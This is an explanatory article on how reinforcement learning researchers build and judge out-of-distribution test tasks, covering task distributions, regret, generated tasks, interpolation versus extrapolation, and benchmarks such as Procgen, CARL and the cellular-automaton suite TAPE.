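# Generating and evaluating out-of-distribution test tasks in reinforcement learning

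## Reinforcement learning tasks and task distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act, for example how to play a video game or steer a robot. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Developers usually want an agent that can handle many related tasks, so they train it on a range of them, such as many game levels or many destinations for a robot. An agent can do well across that range and still fail just outside it, and testing it on more tasks from the same range will not reveal the failure. To find such failures, testers need tasks that could not have come up in training, which are called out-of-distribution test tasks.

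### The parts of a task

The *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment. For a walking robot, it includes the position of the body and the angles and speeds of the joints. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning changes this rule. The environment's *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and its *reward function* gives the number the agent receives as a reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from one run. The aim is to choose the policy with the highest expected return (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

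A *Markov decision process* combines all of this except the policy into one mathematical object. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines it with seven parts: the states, the actions, the dynamics, the reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, the number of steps $T$ in one run (an *episode*), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, so the return is $\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

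A *task* is one such process. Two tasks could have nothing in common, but Beck and colleagues note that researchers usually keep the states and actions the same and vary only the rewards, the dynamics or the starting states.

Most of what follows uses an example from *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). A simulated four-legged robot has to find a goal that it cannot see. It gets a reward of 1 once it comes within a small distance of the goal, and 0 otherwise. For each training task, the simulator places the goal in a random direction at a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so every training goal lies inside a disc of radius 0.5. Because the distance is uniform, the goals are concentrated near the middle, with half of them in the inner quarter of the disc's area. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the robot gets two episodes with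 each goal.

### Families of tasks

Moving the goal changes the reward function but not the robot or its physics. The goal's two coordinates therefore identify the task, and they are called the *task parameter* or *context*. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the latter term for a family of decision problems whose dynamics and rewards depend on a fixed, hidden parameter. Its motivating example is a website where visitors respond differently depending on their age, location and device, and the site must infer each visitor's type.

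Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general way of describing training and testing. A *contextual Markov decision process* adds two things to the ordinary kind, a set $C$ of possible contexts and a probability distribution $p(c)$ over them. Drawing a context $c$ fixes a single task $\mathcal{M}_c$, and the context may not change until the episode ends. The score of a policy $\pi$ on the family is its expected return averaged over the draw,

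$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right].$$

The experimenter then picks one subset of $C$ for training and another for testing. The distribution $p(c)$ is the *task distribution*, and the set of tasks that training can produce is the *training range*. For the robot, the training range is the disc.

In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is a random seed rather than a position. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 seeds and tests it on the full distribution of levels. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the context into a pair $(c_d, c_r)$, for the dynamics and the rewards respectively, which helps when an agent has seen plenty of variety in one and hardly any in the other. It also matters whether the agent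 can observe the context. The robot in the example has to search for the goal because it does not receive the goal's coordinates, which would let it simply walk there.

### Zero-shot tests, few-shot tests and regret

In a *zero-shot* test, the agent gets no practice on the new task. Kirk and colleagues allow no training on the test tasks and no data from them, and they score the agent on its return from a single episode. An agent with memory may still adjust its behaviour within that episode.

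*Meta-reinforcement learning* relaxes the condition by allowing the agent a few episodes to adapt to a new task at test time. The agent learns to adapt this quickly by training on many tasks. This training has an outer loop, which is ordinary, slow training across the whole task distribution, and it produces an inner loop, which is the quick adaptation itself. In RL², a well-known method, the inner loop is a neural network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. A good hidden-goal agent spends its first episode searching and in the second walks straight to the place where it found the reward. By comparison, a standard algorithm that starts from scratch on one goal-finding task may need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment, according to Beck and colleagues.

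$H$ is the number of episodes the agent spends on one task, and $K$ is the number of initial exploration episodes (the "shots") that don't count toward the score. With $K=0$, every step counts. The choice of $K$ affects what the agent learns, because risks it takes during the exploration episodes don't lower its score. A "few-shot adaptation" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $K$ and $H$.

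The term *zero-shot reinforcement learning* can be misleading. In a growing body of work, it means inferring a new objective from a large dataset already labelled with the new rewards, then acting without further training. Grigsby and colleagues point out that this approach is, by design, unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where the agent has no prior data on the task.

To measure how much an agent loses on a task, Ajay and colleagues use *regret*, the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets, averaged over its $k$ episodes:

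$$\text{Regret} = G^{*} - \frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_k}{k}$$

Here $G^{*}$ is the highest expected return any policy can reach on the task, and $G_i$ is the agent's expected return in its $i$-th episode.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and walking straight there takes 50 of the 200 steps. The best achievable return is 150. A robot that searches for 120 steps in its first episode and walks straight to the goal in its second receives 80 and then 150, an average of 115, so its regret is 35. Even a perfect searcher would have some regret, because regret is measured against a policy that is given the goal's location in advance.

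Regret has an advantage over raw return when the test goals are farther away. A more distant goal takes longer to reach, so even a flawless robot gets a lower return. Regret removes this effect by subtracting the robot's return from the best achievable return. This requires knowing the best achievable return, which is easy to estimate for a walk across an empty floor but may not be for a task that a program has just generated.

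### Why fresh goals from the same disc are not enough

Testing the robot on new goals drawn from the disc shows whether it has memorised particular training goals. A good score on this test does not indicate how well the robot will perform on goals outside the disc.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) illustrates the best search strategy for a small grid where the agent starts in a corner and the goal is somewhere in a marked area. The strategy initially assigns equal probability to every cell in the area and zero to every other cell. It then visits the possible cells one by one, ruling out each that doesn't contain the goal. It enters cells with zero probability only on the way to other cells, because searching them would waste steps. So the better an agent has learned the training distribution, the less reason it has to search for goals outside that distribution.

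Suppose two robots sweep the disc in the same efficient order. If they find nothing, the first sweeps the disc again and the second moves outwards. They behave identically on any goal inside the disc, so training there does not favour either robot, and their test scores there are identical however many fresh goals the tester draws. On a goal outside the disc, at radius 0.6, the second robot succeeds given enough time, but the first never does.

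Ajay and colleagues work through a simplified version in which the size of the loss can be calculated. The agent explores at random until an episode happens to end on the goal, and from then on it returns there. If exploration ends on goal $g$ with probability $d(g)$, the agent needs $1/d(g)$ episodes on average to find it, and they take this number as the regret. Minimising the average of $1/d(g)$ over a training distribution $p(g)$ makes $d(g)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(g)}$. Say that half of all possible goals lie inside the usual region and half outside, and that 1% of training tasks have a goal outside. The best explorer for that training distribution then ends on any given outside goal about a tenth as often as on any given inside goal, and takes about ten times as long to find it. That is slow, but it works. If no training goals lie outside, $d(g)$ is zero there and the regret is infinite.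 (In a real test the clock runs out after a few episodes, so "infinite" comes down to losing all the reward on offer.)

Both arguments concern ideal agents, and trained networks are not ideal. Zintgraf and colleagues' method, variBAD, comes close to the best strategy on their grid, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has shown or proved the same for more complicated task distributions. A real robot may leave the disc by mistake and find a goal there by luck. That makes its behaviour outside the disc harder to predict, which if anything strengthens the case for testing it there.

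Experiments support the theory. Grigsby and colleagues trained agents to reach hidden goals in wind from every direction, but left one quadrant of goals out of training. A standard meta-reinforcement learning agent did well on new goals in the three training quadrants and much worse in the missing one. They also trained a simulated two-legged walker on 10,000 variations of its body and joints, always with the same reward for walking forwards. When the test reward was for walking backwards or crouching, the standard agent failed to adapt, so the variety in dynamics did not make up for training on a single reward function.

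### Generative models of tasks

Grigsby and colleagues observe that fast simulators and language models that write code are making new environments easier to create. Reward functions are harder to create, because it is difficult to anticipate every objective an agent may have to pursue. One way to obtain tasks outside the training range is to learn a model of the training tasks and use it to generate new ones.

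A *generative model* imitates the process that produced some data, so that running it produces more data of the same sort. The most relevant kind here is the variational autoencoder, which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models. The *encoder* compresses a piece of data into a short list of numbers, the *latent vector*. (Strictly, it outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors, usually a centre and a spread.) The *decoder* turns a latent vector back into data. The variational autoencoder also has a *prior*, a fixed and simple probability distribution over latent vectors, typically a bell curve centred on zero in each coordinate. To generate new data, one draws a latent vector from the prior and passes it through the decoder, as *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) sets out.

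The prior makes the second step reliable. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that an autoencoder without a prior may encode its training data in isolated clusters separated by large empty regions. A vector from an empty region could decode into anything. Training a variational autoencoder therefore penalizes encodings that are far from the prior, which keeps the region around zero well filled.

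With tasks in place of pictures, the data are records of play. In the version that Ajay and colleagues use, the encoder takes a record $h$ of what the robot did and which rewards it received, and outputs a distribution $q_\psi(z|h)$ over latent vectors $z$. The decoder $r_\omega(s,a,z)$ takes a state, an action and a latent vector, and outputs a predicted reward. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t}\left(r_\omega(s_t,a_t,z)-r_t\right)^2 + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_\psi(z|h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

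averaged over recorded episodes. The first term is the error in the predicted rewards. The second is the penalty, a measure of how far the encoding lies from the bell-curve prior. If $z$ stays fixed while the state and action vary, the decoder becomes a complete reward function. One latent vector is therefore one task: for the robot, one place where the reward is. A task whose rewards or dynamics come from such a model, and not from the real environment, is an *imagined task*.

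Typical samples from the prior produce tasks that resemble the training tasks, because the model learned to reproduce those. Generating tasks further from the training distribution requires a different way of choosing $z$.

### Generated tasks as training material and as tests

Generated tasks can be used for training or for testing. DiAMetR, the method of Ajay and colleagues, uses them only for training. It generates goals further and further outside the disc and trains additional policies on them. The researchers test the method in the real simulator, on goals in rings that they chose by hand. The innermost ring runs from radius 0.5 to 0.55 and the outermost from 0.65 to 0.7.

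That division makes errors in the imagined tasks tolerable. If the decoder spreads a reward over half the floor or leaves it out, the robot wastes some practice, but any serious damage will show up in its scores in the real simulator. A test built from imagined tasks has no such later check. A robot that fails because there is no reward to find gets the same score as one that cannot search, and a robot that passes may have faced a goal inside the disc. Evidence that imagined tasks improve training does not rule out either problem, because a rough or partly broken task can still be useful practice.

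A valid test task must also be relevant to the tasks that the agent will encounter in use. Kirk and colleagues note that, for benchmarks in general, a test score is clearly a good measure when the test tasks are close to the eventual ones, but in reinforcement learning they are often very dissimilar. Researchers at least know what a hand-chosen ring of goals tests, whereas they have to decode a random latent vector and inspect the resulting task to find out what it tests.

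Using one generator for both training and testing creates another problem. Once a robot has practised on imagined goals out to radius 0.7, those goals are part of its training range, so testing it on new goals from the same generator is no more informative than testing it on new goals from the original disc.

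## What it means for a test task to lie outside the training distribution

In meta-reinforcement learning, the strict definition compares two probabilities. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call a task $M$ out-of-distribution when

$$p_{\text{train}}(M) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{test}}(M) > 0.$$

A test task lies outside the training distribution if it can appear in testing but never in training. For the robot whose training goals all lie in a disc of radius 0.5, a goal at radius 0.6 is such a task.

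When tasks form a continuum, $p$ in the formula has to mean a probability density. The robot's goal can be anywhere in the disc, so the probability of drawing any exact point is zero, even inside the disc. The density is positive at radius 0.3 and zero at radius 0.6.

The definition also doesn't distinguish tasks just outside the training distribution from tasks far outside it. Goals at radius 0.501 and radius 50 are both outside the training range, but a robot that walks along the edge of the disc will probably come close enough to the nearer goal to collect the reward, while it could never walk as far as the other in one episode.

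The distance between training and test tasks affected agents' scores in an experiment on hidden goals placed on the edge of a circle. Xiong and colleagues divided the edge into four arcs, trained agents on one arc and then let them adapt to goals on another. Every pairing of two different arcs is out-of-distribution in the strict sense, but agents trained on the arc opposite the test arc generally scored lower than agents trained on a neighbouring one.

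### New frequencies and new tasks

A test distribution can differ from the training distribution without containing any new tasks. In an *in-support shift*, the training distribution could produce every test task, but the tasks appear with different frequencies at test time. In an *out-of-support shift*, which is the case the strict definition describes, the test includes tasks that the training distribution could never produce.

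In the robot's training, half the goals fall in the inner quarter of the disc's area. Suppose a tester instead spreads goals evenly over the disc, so that a quarter of them fall there. If the robot finds 90% of the inner goals and 60% of the outer ones, its success rate is 75% on the training distribution and 67.5% on the test distribution. The score drops only because a larger share of the test goals are outer ones. The tester could have predicted the new score without running the test by weighting each training result by $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$, which is 0.5 for the inner goals and 1.5 for the outer ones.

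For a goal at radius 0.6, the denominator is zero, so reweighting results from the disc can't give the robot's score there. Measuring that score requires testing the robot on a goal at that radius.

In practice the boundary is less sharp, because training is finite. If a certain kind of task has a probability of one in a billion and training draws ten thousand tasks, the agent will almost certainly never train on one. Such tasks are formally in the support of the training distribution, but the agent is no better prepared for them than if their probability had been zero.

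### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues sort test tasks by where their parameters lie relative to those of the training tasks, which the label "out-of-support" does not specify. Their example is an agent trained in a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity. In some training tasks friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. On a chart of friction against gravity, the training tasks form two lines that meet at the corner (1, 1).

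*Interpolation* means testing between known values of a parameter. *Combinatorial interpolation* means testing new combinations of values that the agent has met separately, such as low friction together with low gravity. *Extrapolation* means testing beyond all the known values. The survey gives two points for each:

| Friction | Gravity | Label in the survey | Inside the convex hull of the training tasks? |
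|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | interpolation | yes |
| 1 | 1 | interpolation | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | combinatorial interpolation | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | combinatorial interpolation | no |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | extrapolation | no |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | extrapolation | no |

The last column shows a mistake in the survey. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the shape that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them. Here it is a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so it contains only points whose friction and gravity sum to at least 1.5. The survey defines combinatorial interpolation as lying inside this hull but off the training lines, yet both of its examples lie outside the hull, with sums of 1.4 and 1.0. The examples do satisfy a looser rule, that each value falls within its training range. That rule also matches the plain meaning of "new combinations of known values".

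The two rules disagree about a quickly growing share of parameter combinations as parameters are added. If training varies each of $d$ parameters alone and holds the others at a corner value, the hull fills only $1/d!$ of the box of possible combinations, which is half the box for two parameters and 1/120 for five.

An interpolated task can also be out-of-support. If training used friction from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1, a test at 0.75 would lie between known values, but training could never produce it. Parameters with no order, such as game mode or colour scheme, cannot be interpolated, so a tester can only combine known values in new ways or introduce a new one.

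### How hard each kind is

The 2023 version of the survey ranks these tests by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered parameter is probably easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered parameter. Extrapolation along an ordered parameter is harder, and an entirely new value of an unordered parameter is hardest. Difficulty also rises with the number of parameters that are outside their training range at once, and falls if training covered a wider range of each. Kirk and colleagues thought standard methods were unlikely to extrapolate at all without practice on the new task, because training gives a policy no information about what to do at values it has never seen. They expected success to require prior knowledge built into the agent, or adaptation during the test.

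Later results fit the ranking in one environment but not in another. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) trained agents that infer a hidden physical parameter from recent experience. Each test varied a single ordered parameter inside and outside its training range. They scored agents on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained only on the default setting gets 1. A pendulum agent trained on lengths from 0.07 to 1.58 scored 1.01 on new lengths inside that range and −0.03 on lengths outside it, which went up to 10. A four-legged robot trained with torso masses from 25 to 75 scored 1.04 inside that range and 1.06 outside it, on masses from 1 to 100.

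The robot's result is a little weaker than it looks. The two reference agents face the same mass as the agent under test, so a score of 1.06 means that the tested agent kept up with the reference agent, whose own return may have fallen. The average also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, and only one in six of the runs outside the range used a mass of 1, so a complete failure at that mass might not show in the average. Still, the gap between the two environments is far too large for the scale to explain, and the term "extrapolation" covers both.

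### Directions on a circle

It is sometimes unclear whether a test task counts as extrapolation. *Meta-DT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot from recorded data to walk in a goal direction. One experiment drew training directions from 0 to $1.5\pi$ (0° to 270°) and test directions from $1.5\pi$ to $2\pi$ (270° to 360°). Every test angle is numerically larger than every training angle, which makes this extrapolation.

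But 360° is the same direction as 0°, so the held-out quarter has training directions at both ends, and no test direction is more than 45° from one of them. If we measure angles from −180° to 180° instead, the same test directions lie between −90° and 0°, with training directions on either side, so the test requires interpolation.

The reward function makes the case for interpolation stronger. Wang and colleagues describe the reward as the robot's velocity multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its movement and the goal direction. With that rule, the reward for walking at 315°, the middle of the held-out quarter, is

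$$r_{315^\circ} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(r_{0^\circ} + r_{270^\circ}\right).$$

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. The test task that looks hardest therefore has the same best policy as the unweighted average of two training tasks.

Meta-DT, the method in the experiment, had a return of 412.67 on the held-out quarter and 412.00 on ordinary held-out directions from the whole circle. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to extrapolate using a learned model of the environment that captures what all the directions share. Interpolation around the circle would explain the returns equally well. The held-out quarter was still harder for some other methods. Four rivals had returns between 247 and 287 on the ordinary directions, and three of them fell below 210 on the held-out quarter.

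Training could never produce these directions, whichever coordinates are used. Renaming tasks one for one doesn't change which tasks training can produce, so a task that is out-of-support in one set of coordinates is out-of-support in all of them. Whether a task counts as "interpolation" or "extrapolation" can change with the coordinates, even when the tasks don't lie on a circle. In the friction and gravity example, the point (0.7, 0.75) lies just outside the convex hull, since the two numbers add up to 1.45. If the tester uses the logarithms of friction and gravity instead, the same point lies inside. A claim that an agent extrapolates is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates.

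### Goals that the robot has already walked past

*Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) evaluates LDM, a method that trains on mixtures of learned tasks, using test goals that fall in a gap between two groups of training goals. A four-legged robot trained on hidden goals that were either less than 1 unit from the start or between 2.5 and 3 units away, and the test goals lay in the ring between. The test tasks are out-of-support because no training goal is in that ring. They are interpolation in terms of radius, and they also lie inside the convex hull of the training goals.

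However, the robot has to cross the ring to reach the outer goals, so it passes through the test goals many times during training. Lee and Chung raise this objection and answer that the robot never learns to interpret the rewards of a test task or to stay in the ring until the episode ends.

Working out the rewards supports their answer. The main part of the reward is minus the distance to the goal, measured along the two axes. When the robot stands at radius 1.75, every training goal is at least 0.75 away, so this part of the reward never exceeds −0.75 there during training. In a test with the goal at that spot, it is zero. This combination of a familiar position and a reward of zero is new to the robot, which has to infer the goal from such combinations.

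The objection still matters, because the robot has had plenty of practice at walking across the ring. A good score there is evidence that it can infer a new goal and stop at it, but hardly any evidence that it can move through unfamiliar places. Goals beyond radius 3 would test both abilities.

### Unseen random seeds

The strict definition has the opposite problem with game levels generated from random seeds, where it seems to include too much. Procgen agents usually train on 200 seeds, so any other seed has a training probability of zero and a test probability above zero, which makes it out-of-distribution under the strict definition.

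Kirk and colleagues treat this as a test on the same distribution, since the 200 seeds are a random sample from the generator. The disagreement arises because "training distribution" can mean either the list of tasks that the agent trained on or the process that produced the list. If it means the list, almost every test on fresh tasks counts as out-of-distribution, including the ordinary held-out directions for Meta-DT, and the term stops being useful.

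The remedies differ too. If an agent does well on its 200 training levels and badly on new ones from the same generator, it has overfit to those levels. Training on more seeds should help with this, but it won't add kinds of levels that the generator cannot make.

Seed numbers also don't indicate how similar two levels are. The level from seed 201 is no more likely to resemble the one from seed 200 than the one from seed 7, so a tester cannot interpolate or extrapolate between seeds and can only choose how many to train on. Some unseen seed may produce a level with more enemies than any training level had, but the tester won't know which. Kirk and colleagues point out that to measure that kind of novelty, researchers have to label the generated levels or expose the generator's internal settings. They recommend environments that combine random generation with parameters the researcher can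 set.

### New parameters, new states and new behaviour

A task with a new parameter may still consist entirely of situations that the agent could have practised. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *reachable* if some sequence of actions in the training tasks has a non-zero chance of leading to it. Any state the agent can get to from a reachable state is also reachable, so a policy that is optimal in every reachable state is optimal on every test task that starts in one.

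One experiment uses a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent trains on 40 combinations of starting position, facing direction, goal and doorway layout. One test set changes only the starting position and direction. These tasks are new, but the agent could have reached all their starting states during training. A second test set also changes the doorways to a layout that never occurred in training. The agent can't move doorways, so every state in these tasks was unreachable during training. Agents that explored more during training did better on both test sets, although the mathematical argument covers only the reachable one.

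*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) applies the distinction between reachable and unreachable states to whole tasks. It studies only tasks that start in unreachable states, arguing that more thorough exploration trivially improves results on the others. In an unreachable task, the agent has to generalise to states it could not have encountered in training, no matter what it did.

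Witty, Lee and colleagues had already made a similar distinction in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using familiar terms. They use "interpolation" for good performance in reachable states that the agent doesn't normally visit, and "extrapolation" for good performance in unreachable states. Kirk and colleagues would call a new doorway layout halfway between two training layouts interpolation, while Witty and colleagues would call it extrapolation.

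Unreachable states can look ordinary. Witty and colleagues trained agents on Amidar, a video game in which the player earns points by tracing the line segments of a board while avoiding enemies. In one example, they filled in a single segment before the game began, which never happens in training and leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The trained agent's reward dropped by an order of magnitude. In experiments with up to four segments filled in, agents often stood still. The altered boards were not much harder in themselves, since an agent trained on such boards collected 77% of the normal reward.

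The Amidar agent failed after a change to one segment, while the four-legged robot kept up with its reference agent on torso masses well outside its training range, probably because similar ways of walking work for many torso masses. The size of a parameter change is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent has to change its behaviour. The two-legged walker of the previous section, trained only to walk forwards, failed to walk backwards even with the kinds of bodies it already knew.

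Reachability also has a limitation, because Weltevrede and colleagues assume that the starting state reveals the task, as the doorways and the goal do on their grid. In Lee and Chung's tasks, the goal is hidden and can't be inferred from the robot's starting position or joints, so all the tasks start in the same state and count as reachable. Their test tasks count as novel only if the state includes the agent's memory of past rewards.

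### The convex hull in many dimensions

A task defined by friction and gravity takes two numbers to describe, as does a goal position on a floor. Other tasks, such as those defined by the full layout of a game level, take far more. Applying the geometric labels to these tasks raises a problem that *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) describes for machine learning in general.

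They define interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training data, and extrapolation as falling outside it. They then cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that one more point from the same ball lands inside the hull of the others approaches 1 if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and approaches 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points. With any realistic amount of data, practically every new point is extrapolation, even though it comes from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

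Even when real data vary in only a few ways, new samples can fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues show that whether this is likely depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large even if the data lie on a single curve. For example, one angle is enough to describe any walking direction, but if directions are represented as points on a circle, each point lies outside the convex hull of any set of the others.

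Balestriero and colleagues ran a million training images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, through a trained network and described each by a few of the network's 512 internal values. They then checked how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, the smallest convex region containing them all. The share fell from 90% when they used 10 values to 1% when they used 30. Since networks classify images well anyway, the researchers conclude that whether an image lies inside the hull is a poor predictor of how well a model will generalise.

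When tasks have many parameters, labeling a test task "extrapolation" because it lies outside the convex hull of the training tasks tells us little, since a new task from the training distribution would get the same label. A looser rule, which only requires each parameter to stay within the range seen in training, is more informative but also becomes less reliable as the number of parameters grows. Suppose that training uses 200 tasks with 100 independent parameters each. A new task from the same distribution has about a 37% chance of staying within all 100 ranges. With 10,000 training tasks, the chance rises to 98%.

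Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this, finding that most test samples do lie inside the hull of the training samples in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He agrees that the hull is the wrong criterion, however, and reports that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better. His evidence comes from neural networks in general, not from agents facing new tasks, but the better scores on neighbouring arcs in Xiong and colleagues' experiment are consistent with his finding.

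## Benchmarks that hold tasks out of training

Research groups use benchmarks as shared tests to compare their methods. Kirk and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning benchmark as an environment, which supplies the possible tasks, and a protocol, which fixes the tasks used for training and testing. One environment can support many protocols, so readers cannot tell from its name how far the test tasks lie from the training tasks. That distance depends on what the designers hold out, which may be random seeds, parameter ranges, the rules of the simulated world, whole games or kinds of problem.

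### Random seeds

Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, holds out seeds. An agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of one game and is then tested on the game's full distribution of levels. That distribution includes the 200 training levels, but they are such a small share of it that practically every test level is new.

Kirk and colleagues describe three ways to divide up seeds, in which the agent trains on a single seed, on a small set such as Procgen's 200, or on every seed except a few kept for the test. They found no purely seed-based benchmark that trains on one seed, probably because the test would be too hard. Training on nearly all the seeds is common in environments that were not designed to test generalisation, such as the dungeon games MiniHack and NetHack. Such a test can detect memorised levels but little else. Kirk and colleagues would still like it to be the field's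 minimum standard, because researchers used to test an agent on exactly the environment it had trained in.

The main criticism of these benchmarks is the lack of control described in the previous section, which also makes failures hard to explain. If an agent finishes 60% of the new levels in a platform game, its failures might come from wider gaps, more enemies or unfamiliar backgrounds. A single seed sets all of these at once, so it is impossible to tell from the score which ones caused the failures.

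Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 use seeds in this way, though many also have settings that the researcher controls. Obstacle Tower generates its floor layouts at random but lets the researcher choose how the floors look. In MiniHack, the researcher can write part of a level in a description language and let the generator fill in the rest.

### Parameter ranges

Other benchmarks expose the generator's settings from the start. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer et al., 2018) provides control tasks with continuously adjustable dynamics and starting states, so a tester can train an agent on one range of a physical parameter and test it on another. CARL (Benjamins et al., 2021) applies the same idea to a varied collection of environments. Across the collection, the adjustable settings cover dynamics, rewards, starting states and observations, but no single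 environment varies all four.

Holding out a parameter range makes failures easier to explain. When Ndir and colleagues' pendulum agent collapsed on lengths outside its training range, length was the cause because nothing else had changed. But this approach takes more work. Kirk and colleagues note that rearranging objects or changing colours is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and their counts are consistent with this. Of the 55 environments, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the agent observes, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics, with just one varying the dynamics alone.

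Changing a parameter also leaves the underlying law unchanged. A pendulum twice as long follows the same equation, so an agent that had learned the equation could handle both lengths.

### Rules

Pan (2026), in *TAPE*, holds out the law itself. The world is a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, with the two ends joined. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once:

$$s_{t+1} = F_z\left(G(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

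Here $s_t$ is the row, $G$ flips the cell $a_t$ that the agent picked, and $F_z$ applies rule $z$. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. These rules define the elementary cellular automata. The agent has 32 steps to turn the whole row to 0. It sees the row and the time, but not the rule, which stays the same within an episode and changes between episodes.

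The rule determines how hard the task is. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 at the first update, so the agent wins whatever it does. Under rule 204, each cell keeps its value, so the agent only has to switch off the 1s one at a time, and 32 steps are always enough. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, flipping one cell sets off irregular changes that spread along the row.

To choose the test rules, Pan ran each rule briefly and recorded a few statistics, including the share of 1s and the share of cells that change at each step. These statistics place each rule in a feature space. Pan then used farthest-point sampling to pick 30 rules one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked, and kept all 30 out of training.

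Pan trained seven kinds of agent, with 20 independent runs each, because rankings based on only a few runs can be unreliable. Each run lasted 200,000 steps. The scores below are the share of episodes in which the agent turned every cell to 0.

| Agent | Training rules | Held-out rules | Share of success rate kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 4.8% | 66% |
| DQN + CURL | 8.0% | 5.6% | 70% |
| DQN + RAD | 8.2% | 5.6% | 68% |
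| PEARL-DQN | 7.4% | 4.8% | 65% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% | 60% |
| PPO + DR | 6.9% | 4.0% | 58% |
| DreamerV3 | 6.2% | 3.6% | 58% |

DQN and PPO are standard algorithms. CURL and RAD also train on altered copies of the observations, while DR (domain randomisation) varies the environment during training. PEARL-DQN is designed to infer the current rule from recent experience. DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and trains on experience simulated by that model.

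Every agent did worse on the held-out rules, by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The confidence intervals for these drops are at most 0.4 points wide, so luck in training does not explain the result. The intervals reflect only variation between training runs, so they do not show how much the drops would change with a different set of 30 rules.

The plain DQN and PPO agents were also at a disadvantage on every rule, training or held-out, because they chose each action from the current row and the time, with no record of how the row had been changing. They could not tell which rule was in force, so they could at best learn one compromise policy for all the rules. An agent with memory could in principle do much better, since a single update of a random 32-cell row usually shows what the rule does with nearly all eight patterns. PEARL-DQN had such information but scored no higher than DQN on the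 held-out rules.

### Reference scores for the rules

A success rate of 5% is hard to judge without knowing what is achievable. Pan therefore ran a planner that knows the true rule. At each step, it simulates 512 random sequences of eight actions and takes the first action of the best one. It succeeds in 18.7% of episodes. On the held-out rules, DQN succeeds about a quarter as often, and DreamerV3 about a fifth as often.

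An agent can score higher than the planner, which looks only eight steps ahead and tries a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. In a smaller version of the task, with 16 cells and 16 steps, the planner solved rule 30 in 10% of episodes, while a PEARL-style agent trained on rule 30 alone solved it in 95%.

It is also unclear whether the planner's 18.7% success rate applies to the held-out rules. When Pan ran the planner for one episode on each of these 30 rules, it solved 2, or 6.7%. Pan attributes such differences to different mixes of rules and numbers of episodes. Thirty episodes are too few for a precise estimate, but if the planner's true rate on these rules is near 7%, the learned agents did almost as well.

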